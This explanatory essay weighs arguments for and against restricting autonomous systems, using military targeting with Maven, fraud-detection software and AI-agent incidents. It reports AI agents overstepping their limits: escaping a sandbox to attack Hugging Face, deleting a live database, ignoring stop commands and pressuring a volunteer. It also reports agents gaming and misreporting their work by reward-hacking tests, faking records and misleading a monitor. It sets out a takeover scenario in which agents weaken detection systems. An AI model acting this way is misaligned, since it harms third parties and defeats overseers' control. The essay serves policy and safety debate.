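Some of the software may have given a useful warning. Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, although the Pentagon's platform for developing targets had built-in alerts. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that, according to these sources, the decision contributed directly to the strike. The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school and that its intelligence databases had flaws. Some targeting experts think an automatic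 comparison with a public service such as Google Maps could catch such errors.

Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have prevented it. But in later simulations by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 classed a primary school in Iran as a military target between 69% and 72% of the time, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). These simulations, run in November, cannot show what happened in February, but they undermine the assumption that a capable model would have noticed the school.

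Maven's record at recognising objects is also poor. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven was about 60% accurate, and less than 30% accurate in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. This matters most when the military is looking for vehicles or other moving targets. It may not have mattered at Minab, where the building was easy to see and the mistake was about who used it.

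Investigators examined whether AI models or other software were to blame, according to The New York Times, but the Pentagon has not published their conclusion.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" but did not know what part Claude had played in it (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). He said this kind of use did not violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. But if Anthropic does not know how the military used Claude, it cannot know how carefully that human checked Claude's work.

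### Who made the final decision?

David Petraeus, a retired US general, also believes that a person made the final decision in Minab, EconoTimes reports. That would fit normal practice. According to Albergotti, military lawyers examine the list of fixed targets, and reviewers recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone asked for that comparison in Minab, and a reviewer who saw only the outdated file would have had little reason to.

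The pace of the campaign made careful review harder. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. That interval is not the time reviewers had for each target, since the work could be spread over several days and many people. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time for checking is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. The reports that officials skipped checks for the sake of speed also suggest that the pace hindered review.

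Maven, as described, is not an autonomous weapon under common definitions, such as the one UNIDIR adopted in 2016, which cover machines that select and attack targets without further human involvement after launch. UNIDIR warned at the time that this definition might prove too narrow if software became closely involved in choosing targets before launch. International talks on autonomous weapons could produce a ban that does not cover systems like Maven.

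### Should institutions delegate such decisions?

People who oppose giving software this kind of authority can point out that automation increased the number of decisions. A Michigan clerk who misread wage records might have accused a few dozen people before a supervisor noticed, while MiDAS made more than 34,000 false accusations in under two years. Slow manual work had limited the damage that a bad rule or an old file could do. Automation removed that limit without adding an equally fast way to find and correct mistakes. Formal human control did not make up for this, because the people in charge had too little time or information, or trusted the computer too much.

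On this view, some decisions are too serious to leave to software, even if it is usually right. An accusation of fraud can ruin a household before anyone hears an appeal, and people targeted by a missile have no time to make one.

The opposing view is that these were failures of administration and command, and a limit on AI would not have addressed their causes. Robodebt's central calculation was a division by 26, so officials could have applied the same unlawful rule with pocket calculators, though more slowly. Armed forces also killed civilians by mistake long before they had AI. O'Connor recalls that in 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and that investigators blamed human error. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody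 challenges. Lewis thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides.

Better tools might save lives, but the military would have to ask for them, and Lewis says it rarely does. Evidence that AI has already made strikes safer is hard to find. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early US experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no sign that it reduced civilian harm. Civilian harm rose after the military introduced the AI, though that alone does not show that the AI caused the increase.

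The second view is right that a rule about "AI" would have had the wrong target, but it is a weaker objection to a rule about who can make decisions. Requiring an official to approve every fraud finding would have stopped Michigan's computer from accusing anyone by itself, but it would have solved only part of the problem. If officials had reviewed the 40,195 computer-only cases and got 44% wrong, the same share as in cases where staff were involved, they would have made about 17,700 false accusations instead of 34,000. A rule that the agency must have evidence of intent, and must reach the claimant before taking any money, would have done more.

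A requirement for human approval would probably have changed nothing in Minab, because by every available account people already had the final say. If the reports about ignored alerts are correct, a stricter technical limit might have worked better, such as blocking any target whose intelligence was past a certain age until someone rechecked it. That would have restricted the commanders as much as the software, and it would have slowed the campaign. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* argues for another limit on the military, a compulsory pause after grave civilian harm, with an independent audit and a public account of what went wrong. This rule would have come too late for the children in Minab, but it could have forced the military to look for other outdated files before it carried out thousands more strikes.

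## Why do some people conclude that autonomous systems must be restricted?

A taxi that drags a pedestrian, a computer that accuses claimants of fraud and an agent that breaks into another company seem to have little in common, so anyone who wants to restrict autonomous systems as a class needs a reason to expect more such failures, or worse ones. Supporters of restrictions give five reasons: the failures have shared causes, the damage will grow as systems become more capable, some accidents are unavoidable, some accidents leave no chance to learn from them, and companies have too little incentive to be careful. Any of these arguments could be wrong even if the others are right, and they do not all support the same restriction.

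### Shared causes

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, already thought that OpenAI was handling its agents badly. When similar incidents emerged at Anthropic, Marcus (2026), in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, concluded that the whole current generation of agents was untrustworthy. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Agents from several companies have misbehaved in similar ways.
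2. Those companies train their models by similar methods.
3. The shared methods are the likeliest cause of the shared misbehaviour.
4. Other agents trained in the same way will therefore misbehave too, so a limit should cover all of them.

The first premise has good support. In 25 of the 44 cases in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the agent knowingly exceeded its task and tried to hide what it was doing.

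The third also has a plausible mechanism, because training can reinforce reward hacking. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software. The agent found an unknown weakness in the testing interface, copied the original program and received a high reward. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, calls such cheating a strong tendency of AI agents in general. Toner adds that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent incidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

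The most direct objection is that the agents were trained by the same method and also put in the same situation. The worst cases happened in hacking tests with the usual filters turned off, and one contractor's mistake gave the agents internet access in five of the break-ins. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If the test conditions caused the behavior, companies should run safer tests, and restricting agents in ordinary use would achieve little.

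But test conditions better explain how the agents could reach other people's computers than why they attacked them. In the British test, some agents broke the rules even though they had everything they needed to succeed without breaking them. Replit's agent deleted a live database during ordinary work.

The argument is weaker when people use it to claim that the fault is the same everywhere. In the British test, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in a far larger share of runs than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The runs were not independent, but the gap suggests that a developer's choices matter as well as the general method. The argument also applies only to AI agents. Michigan's fraud software followed rules that people had written, so a flaw in how companies train language models does not affect it.

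### Growing damage

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, drew attention to three incidents in March 2026, writing that "three in three weeks is a pattern" (*Rogue AI is already here*, 2026). An agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code. Another deleted a Meta safety director's emails in bulk and ignored her commands to stop. A Chinese agent reportedly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

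Krueger compares these cases with one from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a professor that it could blackmail and hack him. Few people worried, because the chatbot could only produce text. An agent can act on the same words. The argument generalises from this:

1. Developers have not removed the faults behind today's small failures.
2. The same fault can do more damage as agents become more capable and people give them more access.
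3. Small failures are therefore warning shots, and limits should be in place before the large ones.

The Hugging Face break-in did limited damage, but Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

Ajeya Cotra, who helped METR investigate the break-in, thinks the agents are becoming more capable and behaving worse. In an August 2026 essay, Cotra compares the incident with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, which typically involved a single agent editing its own tests or looking up answers. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days, took on research projects that outlasted any one of them, and experimented with faking their records. Cotra writes that this feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

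Cotra presents that figure as an impression of how serious the behaviour was, not as the probability of a takeover. In the takeover Cotra fears, agents first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, using its computers without the staff's knowledge. They weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer, more capable models. Meanwhile, the company hands more of its work to AI, until the agents control the development of their successors. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on AI too. Cotra expects the most advanced agents to be capable of the first step within six months of the essay, or by about February 2027.

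OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, but draws a narrower lesson than Krueger, who wants a global shutdown of advanced AI development. OpenAI takes the incident as evidence of what highly capable agents can do "without proper safeguards". It mainly proposes better safeguards, though it also accepts that it may have to slow the growth of its models' capabilities until the safeguards catch up.

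Some people favor restrictions because total harm could rise even if better models fail less often. Total harm is the number of tasks multiplied by the failure rate and the average harm per failure. Suppose that agents do ten times as many tasks next year and that each failure does 20 times as much harm because people have connected the agents to more important systems. Developers would have to cut the failure rate 200-fold to keep total harm from rising. If people limited the agents' access so that each failure did only twice as much harm, a 20-fold cut would be enough.

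Recent improvements range from less than threefold, between Claude models in Anthropic's simulation, to possibly a hundredfold, from the safeguards on OpenAI's public product. Harm therefore need not grow, but it probably will if people extend agents' access faster than developers improve the safeguards.

The trends are also uncertain. Three incidents in three weeks could come from a rising failure rate or from many more people using agents. Cotra compares one extreme event with earlier ones, but that event had unusual conditions. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, with a shared service through which they could find each other, and this could account for part of the jump.

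### Normal accidents

The third argument is older than modern AI. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, developed it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, and the instruments gave such confusing readings that the operators misunderstood what was happening in the reactor. Perrow argued that accidents like this are "normal" in systems that combine two properties, which Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, define:

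- **Interactive complexity:** parts of the system can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand.
- **Tight coupling:** the parts depend on each other so closely that a change in one rapidly affects the rest.

Both matter. Hospital departments affect each other in surprising ways, but if the pharmacy's computer fails, nurses can usually work from paper for a few hours. A row of dominoes has no such slack, but anyone can see what will happen when the first one falls. If a system has neither slack nor visible connections, a small fault can spread before anyone understands it. The case for restriction is then:

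1. In systems with both properties, small failures will sometimes combine into an accident that no amount of care could have prevented.
2. Many AI systems have both properties.
3. If such a system could cause a catastrophe, people should redesign it or do without it.

Perrow argued against nuclear power in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2011, writing that some complex systems are "just too dangerous to exist".

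In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas applies the theory to AI. He argues that many AI systems are opaque even to their developers, and that those connected to large networks or competing with rivals act too fast for a person to intervene. Opacity may also make near misses hard to recognise, so people may get few warnings. Adding safety devices can make things worse, because each is another part that can fail or react unexpectedly. In an example from Dulac and colleagues, a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature in a Michigan reactor broke off in 1966 and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

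Agents at OpenAI similarly turned a service meant to let them install software without going online into a message board. They also urged each other on. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) calls this danger "strong coupling" and warns that agents that trust each other too readily can spread errors through a group.

But the break-in was probably not a normal accident by Perrow's own standard. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) reserves the term for cases in which "everyone tries very hard to play safe" and fails anyway. Perrow excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima because managers there had neglected safety. OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for the test, and its staff let the agents continue after an alert. The trouble also built up over two months, which gave staff far more time to respond than the operators had at Three Mile Island. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026)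 cautions that anyone who applies the theory to a particular AI system must show which interactions would cause the accident.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, dispute the theory's relevance more broadly. They argue that people usually knew about the hazards before a major disaster, but social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. They reject talk of risk "from AI" as such, and want engineers to examine the whole organisation around each system. If they are right, most disasters are preventable, and the fifth argument, about incentives, matters more than the third.

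Researchers who studied "high-reliability organisations" made the best-known objection to Perrow. They studied air traffic control, aircraft carriers, electricity grids and firefighting teams, and found that some organisations run dangerous operations with very few accidents. They credited shared safety goals, a strong safety culture, careful learning from near misses, and backups. AI companies might be able to achieve similar safety with the same practices.

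Dulac and colleagues reply that these organisations avoided accidents because their systems lacked Perrow's two properties. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, so there is usually time to correct a mistake. The organisations also had nearly complete technical knowledge of their work. AI developers understand their models much less well, so they cannot assume the same habits will protect them.

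Yet Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic. He considered backups almost the only way to make a system safer, and backups add complexity. Engineers can instead simplify a system or separate its parts. Perrow himself later recommended building systems from separate modules, so that a failure in one does not spread.

The theory therefore supports rules about how people connect AI systems more strongly than it supports a ban on autonomy. Such a rule might bar a company from letting thousands of test agents write to the same server. Maas proposes similar measures, including limiting a system's speed or autonomy outside the environment it was built for, and using a variety of designs so that one fault does not hit every system at once. Maas also expects less danger where people act on a system's output slowly enough to catch errors, although Robodebt shows that an institution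 can have years to catch an error and still fail to correct it.

### Failures that leave no second chance

Engineers have made most technologies safer by learning from failures. Uber corrected its software after its car killed Elaine Herzberg, and Waymo has recalled its taxis several times. The argument from irreversibility is that this method has a limit:

1. Learning from failure works only if people are still able to correct the cause afterwards.
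2. A highly capable autonomous system could cause a failure after which they are not.
3. Limits on such systems must therefore come before the first failure of that kind.

One argument for restricting autonomous systems concerns failures that would leave no chance to correct anything, such as a nuclear war or a permanent loss of control. Herzberg's death was irreversible for her and her family, but other people could still prevent similar deaths. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI, said in an interview quoted by Marcus that a loss of control could do far more harm than one nuclear plant melting down. He added that AI companies' safeguards are "nowhere near" what the world expects of a nuclear plant.

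Cotra adds a reason not to wait for clearer evidence, saying on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that "this might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." The July agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, but more capable agents might hide from people, and a company might play down what it found.

The mere possibility of disaster is a weak reason to restrict autonomous systems. Nobody can prove that a medical laboratory will never release a deadly pathogen, but few people would close every laboratory for that reason. Delay can also do irreversible harm. If driverless taxis prevent serious crashes, a city that keeps them out until they are proven safe will have more people killed or disabled on its roads. Supporters of a restriction therefore need to describe a plausible route to disaster and show that the restriction would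 block it.

A false alarm in 1980 suggests what such a restriction might look like. American warning computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing the report with other warning systems, according to *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). The computers could raise an alarm but not launch anything. This is a strong reason to keep software from starting a nuclear attack, but a weaker reason to stop it from watching for missiles.

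Cotra's scenario points to another narrow target, the agents that work inside AI companies and can alter the systems that monitor them. A rule could deny these agents that access without affecting an agent that books train tickets. Writing such a rule doesn't require predicting everything that could go wrong. Dulac and colleagues point out that a ship can carry lifeboats without its designers knowing everything that might sink it.

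### Weak incentives

The last argument is about the companies:

1. A company gains by releasing a system early, while other people bear much of the harm if it fails.
2. Companies have ignored warnings and been slow to notice or disclose failures.
3. Voluntary care is therefore not enough, and the law must require more.

*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that gives direct evidence of deadline pressure at OpenAI. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

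*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) explains how safety standards can slip without anyone deciding to be reckless. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals on its rockets after earlier flights. Each safe landing made the damage seem more acceptable. Under pressure to keep to the schedule, managers began asking for proof that a launch was dangerous instead of proof that it was safe. Barkett and colleagues see the same pressures in AI companies. These companies also write and apply many of their own safety rules, so a company could follow all of them and still drift towards an accident.

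Barkett and colleagues chose *Challenger* and their other cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. All of these cases ended badly, but many organisations work under similar pressure without a disaster. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell from these cases how often such drift ends in disaster.

Companies can also answer that they have their own reasons to be careful, since a company with a bad reputation can lose customers. OpenAI published a detailed report that no law required, let outsiders examine part of the evidence, and delayed its next model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices, as Axios reported. Anthropic searched for incidents that the victims had not noticed.

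But much of this care came after a public embarrassment. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, and Anthropic began its search after OpenAI's announcement. Toner writes that no AI policy in force at the time would have required anyone to tell the public or even the government. A company that discovered a similar break-in before its victim did could have kept quiet.

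This argument supports outside scrutiny more directly than limits on autonomy. Toner proposes regular tests, perhaps every three months, of the best models companies use internally, and eventually inspectors who work inside the companies, as they do at large banks. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to lead the inquiry after any serious incident.

Regulators can drift too. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the US aviation regulator let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work, and the regulator's managers overruled their own engineers' concerns. Barkett and colleagues therefore want outside evaluators to have their own funding and access that does not depend on the developer's cooperation.

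### A permanent limit and a temporary recall

Two of the best-known calls for restriction differ in what they cover and how long they would last. Mitchell and colleagues want nobody to develop fully autonomous agents, while Marcus wants companies to withdraw a class of existing agents until the companies have fixed them.

| | Mitchell and colleagues | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Agents that write and run their own code beyond set limits | Open-ended agents with internet access |
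| What should happen | Nobody should develop them | Companies should take them off the market |
| How long | Permanently | Until the agents can be fixed |

Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face published their paper 17 months before the break-in there. They describe five levels of control that a model can have. At the first level, it only produces text. At the second, it chooses between paths that a programmer has laid out. At the third, it picks tools, and at the fourth, it decides whether to keep going. At the fifth, it creates and runs new code. They compared the benefits and risks for 14 values, including privacy, safety and accuracy, and concluded that risks to people increase with the control they give up. They accept agents below the fifth level, as long as people keep some control.

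They argue from how such systems work and from published examples, not from measured failure rates. Exactly which systems they would restrict is also unclear. Ordinary coding agents already write and run code, so whether they are fully autonomous depends on what counts as a set limit. If a sandbox counts, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not designed to be fully autonomous and became so only when they escaped it.

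Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in full autonomy, although they expect some benefits, such as efficiency, to grow as autonomy increases. They argue that people can have most of these benefits and keep the power to say no. That is plausible for an agent that drafts a report overnight for someone to check in the morning, but less so for one that must respond to a cyberattack within seconds.

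The two proposals would cover different products. Marcus's recall would cover a shopping agent that can visit any website but cannot write code, while Mitchell and colleagues might accept it. They might object to an agent that freely rewrites a factory robot's software, which Marcus's recall would not cover if the robot were offline.

### Are agents like cars with defective brakes?

Marcus argues that companies should withdraw untrustworthy agents "just like a car with defective brakes". The comparison is partly right, because a driver whose brakes fail does not need to know why before leaving the car at home. Likewise, if agents sometimes attack strangers' computers, their developers' failure to find the cause is no reason to keep them running. Bad brakes also endanger pedestrians who never agreed to the risk, just as a rogue agent endangers companies that never used it.

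But a recall withdraws products, and the agents behind the worst incidents were in tests. OpenAI's research prototype was never on sale, so a recall of public agents would have left it running, and the companies could have continued the same tests with the same faults. The comparison works much better for the agents that deleted a customer's database or a user's emails.

A mechanic can show that repaired brakes work by measuring how far the car travels before it stops, but no comparable test exists for agents. Krueger argues that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Marcus proposes a temporary recall, but it could last indefinitely unless a regulator defined in advance what counted as fixed. Krueger might welcome an indefinite recall.

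The case for a recall also depends on how often the fault appears. Few people would object to one if one agent in ten misbehaved in ordinary use, but many would if only one in ten million did. Nobody has published a rate that would settle the question.

California barred Waymo's taxis from freeways but not from city streets, which may make them a closer comparison than a car with bad brakes. A regulator could likewise let agents read web pages but stop them from logging in to other people's systems or uploading code until their developers had passed an agreed test. This limit would have to be enforced technically, because agents have already ignored instructions to stop.

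## Why do others see no general threat in these failures?

People who see no general threat in these failures mostly accept the same facts as those who do. The two groups disagree about the causes and about whether fixing each one separately will be enough. Many who see no general threat still want something done. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches the social and economic impact of AI at Stanford, calls fears of AI rising up to wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense" in an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. He also asks for public attention to particular near-term risks.

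### One risk at a time

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan developed this position most fully in a September 2026 essay, which they presented as a middle ground between two camps. AI safety researchers had mostly treated the OpenAI incidents as a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model's aims match what its developers intend. They expected worse incidents as agents learned to hide their reasoning. Security practitioners had mostly blamed companies for neglecting basic precautions.

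Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the practitioners about what kind of problem this is. They want companies to put more effort into AI control, which means limiting and monitoring what an agent can do whether or not its aims are sound. An example of control is building a sandbox that an agent cannot leave, rather than training the agent not to leave, which is alignment. They think that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that extra investment in control is likely to achieve more than the same investment in alignment.

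Kapoor and Narayanan still consider the problem unsolved, and they think applying 30-year-old security methods to a new product will not be enough. More capable agents will need better controls, so they call for research into new methods, usable tools based on existing research, and changes inside companies so that staff adopt those tools. They see standards for how AI companies govern themselves as a key way to keep capabilities from advancing faster than safety work.

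Kapoor and Narayanan think safety researchers treat every out-of-control agent as catastrophic because those researchers imagine an endless list of things it might do. They would rather build a defence against each specific danger, starting with cyberattacks, which an agent can carry out autonomously. An agent that designed a dangerous virus, by contrast, would still need a laboratory to make it. Kapoor and Narayanan are unsure whether AI will help attackers more than defenders, but they consider the evidence strong enough for urgent action. They also want defences against biological weapons and the dangers of military AI.

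Kapoor and Narayanan find some reassurance in the fact that the agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. The public reacted fiercely even to fairly small harms, and Kapoor and Narayanan credit safety researchers with keeping up the pressure. This fits what they call the continuity hypothesis. If dangerous abilities develop gradually, people have a chance to respond before the worst happens.

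Their views have changed since their first essay on the subject, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. *AI as Normal Technology* compared AI to electricity and the internet, and argued that people could remain in control of it without "drastic policy interventions". By September 2026 they had acknowledged paying too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, before wide release, and being too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also acknowledged that they had underplayed how unevenly AI improves, and so underestimated how quickly it could advance in fields such as hacking.

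In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out a broader programme in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They favour a range of defences, of which alignment is only one, and call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected.

The first mistake Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge is also the best argument against dealing with risks one at a time. That approach protects people only from dangers someone has foreseen, and these two leading researchers had not thought enough about the danger that led to the Hugging Face break-in. They could answer that many controls work without such foresight. For example, a sandbox that holds will stop an agent whatever it might have done outside. But this protection depends on whether the sandbox holds and whether companies use one.

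*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the first essay, disputes that control is sufficient without alignment. Anthropic's tests give this objection some support. One of its monitors would have missed Mythos 5's attack because of the model's repeated claims that nothing was real. If agents get better at misleading monitors, intentionally or not, control will weaken as the need for it grows. Kapoor and Narayanan are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace, but only with the right investment and policies.

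Their proposal to make companies liable for what their agents do also has a practical weakness. Suppose a break-in would cost its victims $10 million, and a company could prevent it by spending $2 million on monitoring. If the victims were certain to sue and win, the company would save money by paying for the monitoring. If only one break-in in ten led to a successful claim, the company would expect to pay $1 million and could save money by not monitoring. Neither of the victims Anthropic managed to contact in July had noticed the intrusion, and people who don't know they are victims cannot sue. Liability would therefore work better alongside a duty to report break-ins.

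### Missing precautions

Many security practitioners are more skeptical of claims about a new kind of danger. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), Aviv Nahum, who runs a security company, attributes the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents to "preventable security mistakes", not "autonomous rebellion". Ram Varadarajan, another chief executive, argues that when safety depends entirely on the test environment, the weak point is the environment, not the model.

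Some practitioners had seen similar behaviour before. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), Snehal Antani, co-founder of the security company Horizon3.ai, describes a 2019 prototype that a colleague was running on a home network. It found the control page for a sound card, looked up the default password online and logged in. A badly configured firewall then let it out of the network, and it began scanning other systems. Antani says practitioners roll their eyes at the AI companies' "fear-mongering". Evan Peña, of the security company Armadin, describes an agent that tried to break out of its virtual machine to find the flag in a hacking exercise. His company had to add rules and safeguards to stop such behaviour. Both men advise companies to treat agents like employees who might turn against them, by limiting their permissions and logging everything they do.

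These stories weaken one argument for a general threat. Horizon3's prototype predates today's AI agents, so the training methods that Marcus blames cannot explain its behaviour. But the stories also suggest a wider cause, since any system that searches hard enough for a way to reach its goal may find one that its operators forgot to block. Peña calls the agent "relentless" and says it will want to win "at all costs", which is close to what people who fear a general threat believe.

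The omitted precautions may also be the recurring problem. OpenAI left its monitors off, AISI did not watch its tests as they ran, and Irregular mistakenly connected agents to the internet. Lowery (2026), in *Rogue AI agents aren’t flukes, they’re patterns*, attributes the repeated breaches to a gap in governance. Robert Costello, a technology executive quoted by Axios, accepts that every company makes mistakes but expects the leading AI companies to design systems that account for human error.

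Blaming the testers does not clear the agents. Suppose testers wrongly leave one test in 100 connected to the internet, and agents attack outsiders in half of those tests. One test in 200 will then end in an attack. Halving either the testers' error rate or the agents' tendency to attack would cut this to one in 400. Which to work on first depends on cost, not on who is more to blame.

The calculation treats the two numbers as independent, but they may not be. In the OpenAI case, the agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw. More capable agents will find more such flaws, so the share of tests in which they can reach outsiders could rise even if testers don't become more careless. Much of the disagreement between people who trust in better security and those who expect it to fail is about this possibility.

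The British incident raises a different problem, because the agents did not have to escape from anything. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, points out that AISI's test environment worked as designed. The agents could do more than anyone had meant to authorise. A security practitioner could reply that this is also a familiar mistake, and that the usual remedy is to give each user only the access the job requires. AISI wanted its agents to download tools, so it could have let them download files but not post messages or submit code. That rule would have blocked the worst of the attack, but it would be harder to apply to an agent whose job is to send emails or contribute to software projects.

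### Is "rogue" the wrong word?

Other critics object to how people describe the incidents. The most ambitious version of this argument is *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), by Ken Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, who studies computer science and AI alignment at Oxford. They see a contradiction in the idea of a rogue AI, which is supposed to be intelligent enough to overpower humanity but unable to recognize that its instructions have become absurd.

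Archer and Suhendra argue that a chess program can beat any human but can't assess whether the game is worth winning, because it deals only with legal positions. In the real world, people keep facing situations they did not expect. When a plan goes badly, they can ask whether the obstacle is merely technical or the plan no longer makes sense. Archer and Suhendra regard this ability as part of what makes intelligence general, and as what makes people responsible for their actions.

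Others call language models "plot extenders", which carry on a story from its earlier parts but cannot experience it as absurd and take responsibility for changing it. They think that giving a model a body or tools would not by itself remove this inability. In their view, the attack on Hugging Face showed the limits of the models' general intelligence.

The argument may rule out the AI villains of science fiction, but an agent that is good at hacking can do damage without general intelligence in this sense. It may even be harder to stop if it cannot question its task. Archer and Suhendra themselves accept that the systems pose risks.

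Some of the evidence also fits Archer and Suhendra's theory poorly. Several agents refused to join the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's research model stopped its own attack when it concluded that the target was real. Archer and Suhendra could say that these agents were only extending a different plot, in which a cautious assistant refuses to do wrong. But if extending a plot can produce both the attack and the refusal, the theory cannot predict which an agent will choose.

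A more practical complaint is that the word "rogue" shifts blame away from companies. Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, argues that if the public thinks agents act on their own, the people who built them seem less responsible. Ahmed quotes Kate Crawford, an AI researcher, who calls the resulting confusion "accountability laundering". The designer, the deploying company and the user can each blame someone else. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) likewise calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait headlines and obscures important issues. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, finds it plausible that agents will hack their way out of containment, but complains that science-fiction scenarios are mainly a "vessel for fear" and do not lead to realistic policies.

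This complaint is a good reason to choose words carefully, but it becomes misleading when it turns into a claim that the agents only followed orders. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist whom Ahmed quotes, said the agents in the Anthropic case "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do", but nobody had told Mythos 5 to publish a malicious program in a public software library.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column by a writer who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, replies that AI companies can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them. It adds that a company whose data an agent is stealing will care little at that moment whether the agent is sentient. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* accepts that no model "went rogue" but still concludes that capable agents will keep pursuing their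 goals unless something around them reliably stops them. Furze (2026), in *Rogue AI*, goes further, arguing that people should worry precisely because none of the incidents involved a rogue AI, since this means ordinary agents can cause this much trouble while doing assigned work.

### Tests that invited hacking

The worst incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, with reduced safeguards. Gyges (2026) argues in *AI Isn’t That Dangerous* that the agents were told to hack into things and "just hacked into the wrong things", which Gyges considers a reasonable mistake. Alspach (2026) reports in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* that security executives think the cases may not apply broadly to businesses that don't test advanced hacking models, but warn those businesses against relying on an AI provider's built-in safeguards.

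The objection does show that a model that attacks outsiders in a fifth of hacking tests will not attack them in a fifth of ordinary tasks, and OpenAI's own comparison suggests that its usual safeguards make a very large difference. But the testers' instructions do not explain everything the agents did. In the British test, the agents invented people and used them to put pressure on a volunteer, which AISI had not asked them to do. Ahmed reports that AISI said afterwards that it had never before seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world "without specific prompting".

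Researchers will also test every new generation of models under these conditions, because they can't find out the most a model can do without turning off the filters that would stop it. If better models need more demanding tests, the agents with the fewest safeguards will be the most capable.

Safeguards can be missing outside laboratories as well. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, other people can run the model without the original protections. Platformer reports that even a public letter in favour of such models, organised by Nvidia, acknowledges that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Furze mentions an Asia-Pacific government that lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents.

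Milder trouble occurs in everyday use. In another of Furze's examples, someone's AI assistant bumped an Australian off a gym's waiting list. An assistant may have no safeguard against pushing past other people to get its user a place, because nobody thought of that as an attack.

### Small harm so far

AI agents have so far done much less damage than readers of the headlines might think. They stole data and credentials, and their victims had to spend time and money on repairs, but nobody is known to have died in the break-ins. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, sees the problems caused by AI as widespread and multiplying, but sees none that involves "a digital demon that kills us all".

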